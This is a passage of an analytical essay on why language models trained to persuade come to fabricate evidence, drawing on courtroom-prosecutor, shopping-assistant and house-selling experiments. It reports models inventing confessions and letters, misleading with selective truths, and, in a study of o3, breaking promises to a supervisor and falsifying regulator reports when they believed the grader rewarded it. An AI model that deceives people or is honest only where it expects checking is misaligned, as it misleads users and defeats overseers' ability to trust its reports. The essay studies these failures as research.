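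One of their experiments shows how the usual scoring hides an improvement. The researchers had several models answer each question twice and withhold the answer if the two attempts disagreed. For GPT-5, this reduced wrong answers from about 44% of questions to 14%, but also reduced correct answers from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at the number of correct answers would reject the change. Developers use such scores to choose data and training methods, so models can become more likely to guess even if nobody intends it.

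The incentive may be stronger in persuasion training than on a test. A guess that is certain to be wrong scores nothing on a test, but a false claim may persuade a listener as well as a true one if the listener doesn't recognize that it is false. A penalty for wrong answers is also easy to add to a test because there is an answer key, while most persuasion experiments check claims only after training, if at all.

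Telling a model how its answers will be scored may not be enough to stop it from guessing too often. Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 that declining to answer would earn 75% of the credit for a correct answer, which creates the same incentive as a penalty of 3 points per error. The models declined more often than when the stated credit was lower, but each still guessed so often that it would have scored better by never answering. An instruction to persuade only with accurate facts could fail in the same way if a model overestimates how much it knows. The training reward would then have to include a penalty for errors, so that overconfident claims lower the model's reward.

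## What the explanations predict for persuasion-trained models

Direct selection, indirect selection and unpenalized falsehood can each make a model less accurate, so a fall in accuracy doesn't show which one caused it. The explanations differ more in their predictions about the trained model and attempts to correct it.

| | Direct selection | Indirect selection | Unpenalized falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|
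| Accuracy as training continues | Falls while false claims earn more than the true ones available | Falls while the rewarded feature brings errors with it | No fixed direction, but may drift down as honesty training wears off |
| Does the model recognize its false claims? | Often, because it invents them to suit the argument | Less often, if the errors come from going beyond what it knows | Could go either way |
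| Does training it to recognize them help? | Little, because false claims still earn more | Somewhat, if accurate claims persuade as well | Little, because nothing rewards using the knowledge |
| Persuasion lost to a penalty on falsehood | A lasting loss | Little, if the model can keep the rewarded feature without the errors | Little or none |

The predictions about whether a model recognizes that its claims are false are the least firm. The explanations concern the reward, which depends on the audience's beliefs and not the model's, so a model could earn the same reward by lying or by making honest mistakes.

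Soubki and colleagues illustrate a limit of further training with a simulated learner that chooses from a short list of actions. If none of the actions shows a trait, training cannot make that trait more common, even if it would correlate with reward. The untrained prosecutors in the courtroom game already fabricated sometimes, so training could select for fabrication. The steady rise in fabrications that followed suggests that it did, but doesn't show whether the selection was direct or indirect.

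### Asking models about their own fabrications

Wei and colleagues tested whether the prosecutors could recognize evidence they had invented. For each of the two models, the researchers collected three sets of 100 fabrications, one from before training, one from after 50 steps and one from after 100 steps. All three versions of the model then judged every set, so the researchers could separate changes in the fabrications from changes in the model's ability to spot them.

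The test had two versions. In the direct version, the prompt contained the background of the case, the list of evidence, one statement, and the question of whether that statement was true. In the in-role version, the prompt contained the conversation up to the point where the fabrication had appeared. The judge then interrupted with the same question and required a truthful answer for the court record. The error rate was the share of fabrications that the model accepted as true.

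Fabrications from later in training were easier for every version of the model to spot. But later versions were worse at spotting the same fabrications. Both models also made more errors when playing a role than when asked directly.

If training had mainly produced subtle mistakes, such as a slightly wrong detail in a constable's statement, later fabrications should have been harder to spot. A signed confession that appears nowhere on the list is easy to rule out. Direct selection predicts a shift towards blatant inventions like this, because they help the argument most. Indirect selection for specific detail could also cause that shift, since the real evidence contains limited detail.

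The decline in recognition is harder to interpret, because every statement in the test was false. A model that had become more likely to answer "true" would also score lower, and 100 steps of arguing for guilt might have that effect. Adding true statements to the test would show whether the model had lost the ability to tell true from false. If it had, the likely cause is drift, because nothing in the reward required the model to check its claims against the list.

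Wei and colleagues interpret the additional errors the model made in role as hallucination under pressure. However, the model was answering the judge it was trying to convince, so some of those errors could be lies. Earlier speeches may also have contained invented details that made a later invention look better supported. The direct question is therefore a better measure of what the model can recognize.

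Some of the statements may have been hard to classify in any case. The paper's example, from an 1804 murder trial, is "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd." The researchers' rules for counting fabrications exclude claims that something is absent from the record, so this statement arguably should not have been in the test.

### Lying, error and indifference to truth

Wei and colleagues conclude that the fabrications include deception and hallucination. As Carro and colleagues point out, a false statement is a lie only if the speaker believes it is false. But a speaker can make a claim without caring whether it is true. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt called this "bullshit" in a 1986 essay and distinguished it from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth to avoid it.

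Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, propose a way to measure such indifference in language models. They ask a model how likely a statement is to be true, which gives a belief p between 0 and 1. They then record whether the model asserts the statement to a user (y = 1) or denies it (y = 0). Their index is

1 − |r|,

where r is the correlation between p and y across many statements.

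Suppose a model believes half of a set of statements and disbelieves the rest. If it asserts only the statements it believes, r is 1 and the index is 0. If it asserts only those it disbelieves, r is −1 and the index is again 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs. If it asserts 80% of the statements in each half, r is 0 and the index is 1, the value for complete indifference.

Liang and colleagues applied this to shopping assistants before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. A user asks for a product with a particular feature. The assistant's information shows that the cheapest product has the feature, shows that it doesn't, or leaves this out. The table shows how often one of the models, Llama-3-8b, claimed that the product had the feature.

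| The model's information | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing either way | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The index rose by 0.285. The model's answers about what it believed changed much less than its claims to users, so training seems to have weakened the link between its beliefs and its claims more than it made the beliefs less accurate.

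The result shows how direct selection can make a model indifferent to truth, although the reward was user satisfaction rather than belief shift. When a product lacks the feature a user wants, a false "yes" pleases the user more than a true "no", so the reward favors falsehood. When the product has the feature, the reward favors a true "yes". A model can do well either way by saying "yes" without checking. So evidence that a model is indifferent to truth doesn't show that its reward was indifferent too.

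The courtroom models' written reasoning also suggests indifference. In the case about forged bills, the trained 8-billion-parameter model wrote that it needed irrefutable evidence, such as a witness who had seen the forgery take place. It then listed evidence of that kind and presented some of it to the juror. Its reasoning for that speech considered what would convince the juror, but never whether the record contained such evidence. This is only suggestive, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect what determines its answer.

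Wei and colleagues' test covers only fabrications that the model presented, so it can't measure indifference as Liang and colleagues define it. Their index would also require the model's beliefs about true claims and about claims it rejected. Another approach is to train the model to recognize fabrications better and see whether it makes fewer of them.

### Training models to spot fabrications

Wei and colleagues tried this by adding a second task to the courtroom training. While the prosecutor learned to shift the juror's belief, it also learned to label statements as true or false in the in-role format. The additional loss was the average of

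−log p(correct label | conversation, statement).

The researchers scaled this loss so that its gradient, which determines the size and direction of each update, was a quarter as large as the gradient from persuasion. The statements were real evidence, paraphrases of it, real evidence with one detail changed, or fabrications.

The models became almost perfect at identifying fabrications, but they used about as many misaligned strategies (the 11 that the researchers classify as illegitimate) per game as models trained only to persuade. Penalizing these strategies made them much less common but did little to help models identify fabrications.

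These results count against ignorance as the main cause of the fabrications. If the models had invented evidence only because they thought it was on the list, learning that it wasn't should have made them do so less often. The results also count against the version of indirect selection in which errors come from going beyond what the model knows. Direct selection and unpenalized falsehood both predict the results, as does indirect selection if the model knowingly invents details because the reward favors detail.

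However, the models may have reached near-perfect accuracy by a shortcut. The fabrications in the training data averaged fewer than 10 words, while real, altered and paraphrased evidence each averaged 32 to 35. The test contained only fabrications extracted in the same way, so a model could have done very well by rejecting any short statement without comparing it with the evidence. Wei and colleagues added the altered and paraphrased evidence to discourage shortcuts based on length and style, but ruling this one out would have required short true statements.

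The measure of misaligned strategies could also have missed an improvement. It counts how many of the 11 strategies appear in a game, so one fabrication counts as much as six. By the end of ordinary training, nearly every game with the stubborn juror contained at least one fabrication. If detection training had reduced fabrications from six per game to two, this measure would hardly have changed. Counting each fabrication would better test whether recognition helps.

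### Instructions and clean demonstrations

Another approach is to make the model more honest before persuasion training begins. Wei and colleagues gave some models a prompt that defined 31 permitted strategies and 11 forbidden ones. Before any reinforcement learning, the prompt reduced misaligned strategies per game by 6.2% for the 4-billion-parameter model and 13.8% for the 8-billion-parameter one.

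Demonstrations had a larger effect. The researchers set aside 200 trials, had a model argue them, kept only the games in which an automated check found none of the 11 strategies, and fine-tuned the prosecutors on 614 of those games. When the games came from the untrained prosecutors, misaligned strategies fell by 19.2% for the smaller model and 27.2% for the larger one. When they came from GPT-5.4-mini, a stronger OpenAI model, misaligned strategies fell by 45.1% for the smaller model and 16.4% for the larger one.

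Most of this improvement disappeared once the models started training on belief shift alone. They quickly returned to misaligned strategies, but those that had learned from GPT-5.4-mini were still better than the others after the same number of steps.

The rapid return of misaligned behavior is hard to explain if falsehood merely goes unpenalized. Honest arguments would then receive as much reward as dishonest ones, so a model that starts out more honest should stay more honest, apart from drift. The return suggests that the reward favored the misaligned strategies or something that accompanied them. But the effects of light fine-tuning on 614 games may also be easy to undo. Training some of the models on shuffled rewards would show how much of the improvement wears off without selection.

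An instruction to be accurate worked much better in the conspiracy theory experiments, but no later training in those experiments rewarded the model for ignoring it. In the courtroom game, the 4-billion-parameter model could repeat the rules and still break them. In one assault case, it wrote that it would make "no false claims or misrepresentation" and, in the same reasoning, planned to introduce a new letter from the victim's secretary, though the evidence contained no such letter. In its speech, the model presented the letter as a threat by the defendant, although the text it had invented was a warning to him.

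### Penalizing misaligned strategies

Changing the reward had a more lasting effect. Wei and colleagues trained the prosecutors for 200 steps with the penalized reward

r − 0.3 × n,

where r is the original reward and n is the number of misaligned strategies that appear in the game. Using a strategy therefore increases the reward only if it raises the juror's final probability of conviction by more than 0.3. The stubborn juror can move by at most 0.9, so three misaligned strategies would cancel even a perfect result.

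All the models in the table had the prompt with permitted and forbidden strategies.

| Model and preparation | Fall in misaligned strategies | Gain in belief shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4B, no demonstrations | 56.7% | 27.3% |
| 8B, no demonstrations | 55.3% | 26.0% |
| 4B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 72.1% | 31.0% |
| 8B, GPT-5.4-mini demonstrations | 60.5% | 48.5% |

Without the penalty or the special prompt, belief shift had risen by about 76% for the smaller model and 132% for the larger one, in half as many steps. The penalized models still became more persuasive during training, but by much less. Demonstrations from the prosecutors themselves made little difference to the final result.

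Most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, such as telling the juror what probability to assign. Distortive strategies, which include false information and misrepresentation, were harder to remove. One reason may be that coercive language is easy to leave out. A prosecutor can stop insisting that guilt is 98% certain and keep the rest of the speech, but removing an invented confession leaves a gap in the case.

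The design of the penalty may have contributed too. The penalty for false information is 0.3 however many false claims a game contains, so each fabrication after the first adds nothing to it. Because training compares attempts at the same trial, the penalty also cancels out unless some attempts avoid fabrication. Demonstrations may have helped by making such attempts more common. A penalty for each fabricated claim would train the model to make fewer of them even before it could avoid them completely.

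### Why honesty cost persuasion

The smaller gain in persuasion might mean that false claims had helped the models persuade, as direct selection predicts. It might also mean that the models hadn't yet found the best honest arguments. Wei and colleagues attribute the small gains of the models without demonstrations to this second cause, limited exploration of effective legitimate strategies.

The 8-billion-parameter model's results support the explanations. With GPT-5.4-mini's demonstrations, the model reduced its misaligned strategies more and gained nearly twice as much in belief shift. If honesty alone caused the loss of persuasion, a larger improvement in honesty should have come with a smaller gain in belief shift. The demonstrations must have taught the model something about arguing well within the rules.

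In the case of the sailor's stolen clothes, the unpenalized model had invented a written confession and a surveillance video. In a published game on the same case, the same 4-billion-parameter model, now trained with demonstrations and penalties, cited the discovery of the clothes under a bed, the defendants' false denials and a remark one of them made on arrest. The juror's probability of guilt rose to 0.35 after the first speech and 0.82 after the second. In this case, at least, the model could achieve most of the available shift in the juror's belief without inventing evidence.

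Other research suggests that persuaders rewarded only for the final outcome miss some effective arguments. Liu and colleagues trained persuaders on simulated listeners that resist pressure, and also rewarded progress during the conversation. After each turn, they asked the listener model three yes-or-no questions, including whether it felt more open to the proposal, and rewarded the persuader when the answers improved. This persuader won full agreement in 52.5% of the test scenarios, compared with 35.8% for the best version trained from the same 4-billion-parameter model without these rewards. However, neither reward included accuracy, so the additional successes may not have come from honest arguments.

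There is also some evidence that falsehoods helped the models persuade in the courtroom game. The best of the penalized models reached about the same trade-off between persuasion and misaligned strategies as GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5, which are much more capable but weren't trained on the game. If strong honest arguments were easy to find, the more capable models might be expected to do clearly better than the small ones. In some trials, it may be impossible to convince the stubborn juror honestly.

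The penalty also covered much more than false claims. Since most of the reduction was in coercive strategies, some of the lost persuasion may have come from putting less pressure on the juror. Penalizing only false information and misrepresentation would give a cleaner estimate of how much falsehood contributed to persuasion. Longer training would also help distinguish the explanations, because a loss due to poor exploration should shrink as the model improves, while a loss due to direct selection should remain.

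Honesty seems to have lowered performance only slightly in the house-selling task. Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B using KTO for success alone, and also in several other ways.

| Training | Task success | Buyer's distance from the truth |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Imitating dialogues | 0.52 | 0.37 |
| Imitating filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| KTO, for success | 0.40 | 0.44 |
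| KTO, against deception | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| KTO, for both | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| PPO, against deception | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The model trained with PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, deceived buyers least but also had a lower success score. Success fell by about the same amount in the model trained only to succeed, which was no more honest than before. These training methods therefore seem to have caused the drop, rather than the penalty on deception. Imitating filtered dialogues made the model more honest without reducing its success.

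The unpenalized-falsehood explanation predicts this, and the indirect-selection explanation allows it. This finding doesn't contradict the courtroom result, because a seller whose house has at least one attractive feature can often give an honest reason to visit, while a prosecutor with weak evidence may have no honest way to win.

A penalty on false claims also leaves room for paltering, or misleading with true statements. In its first two speeches about the stolen clothes, the penalized prosecutor didn't mention that one defendant's wife had testified that she carried the bag into another room herself. This omission breaks none of the 11 rules. Before Liang and colleagues' training, paltering and unverified claims were associated with similar losses in the quality of users' choices. Afterwards, the loss associated with paltering had nearly doubled, while the loss associated with unverified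 claims had barely changed. Abdulhai and colleagues' measure is harder to satisfy with selective facts, because it scores what the buyer ends up believing.

### Honesty that depends on the grader

A penalty depends on a grader, here the language model that checks for misaligned strategies. A prosecutor could learn to avoid making false claims or to avoid whatever the grader penalizes. As long as the grader is accurate, both lead to the same behavior in training.

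In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues developed a way to tell such models apart. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure it, they fine-tune two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing tasks at any cost while the company's leadership wants honesty. The other set reverses these preferences. If the copies behave differently in the same situation, the difference shows whose wishes the model follows.

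The researchers applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task. The late version broke its promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

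These tests show that a model's honesty can come to depend heavily on what it predicts a grader will favor. They involved programming and reporting tasks, so they don't show that persuasion training has the same effect. If models penalized for fabricating during persuasion training learn honesty in this way, they might fabricate again wherever they predict that nobody will check.

In Wei and colleagues' tests, the penalized prosecutors also used fewer misaligned strategies with a different model as the juror, and in the conversations about houses and nutrition. The reduction is therefore unlikely to be specific to the original courtroom. However, the same grader design identified the strategies in training and in these tests, so a model that had learned to avoid detection could look honest in all of them. The doctoral students' check of the grader included penalized models, but the students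 were reviewing verdicts it had already given, which may have made them less likely to notice what it had missed.

Højmark and colleagues' method could test this more directly. Researchers could teach one copy of a penalized persuader that its grader checks every claim, and another that its grader looks only at belief shift, then count fabrications in the same trials. A small model may have learned little about graders after 200 steps, in which case the copies should behave alike. The risk is probably greater for large models after long training, since the late version of o3 was much more sensitive to its beliefs about the grader than the early one.
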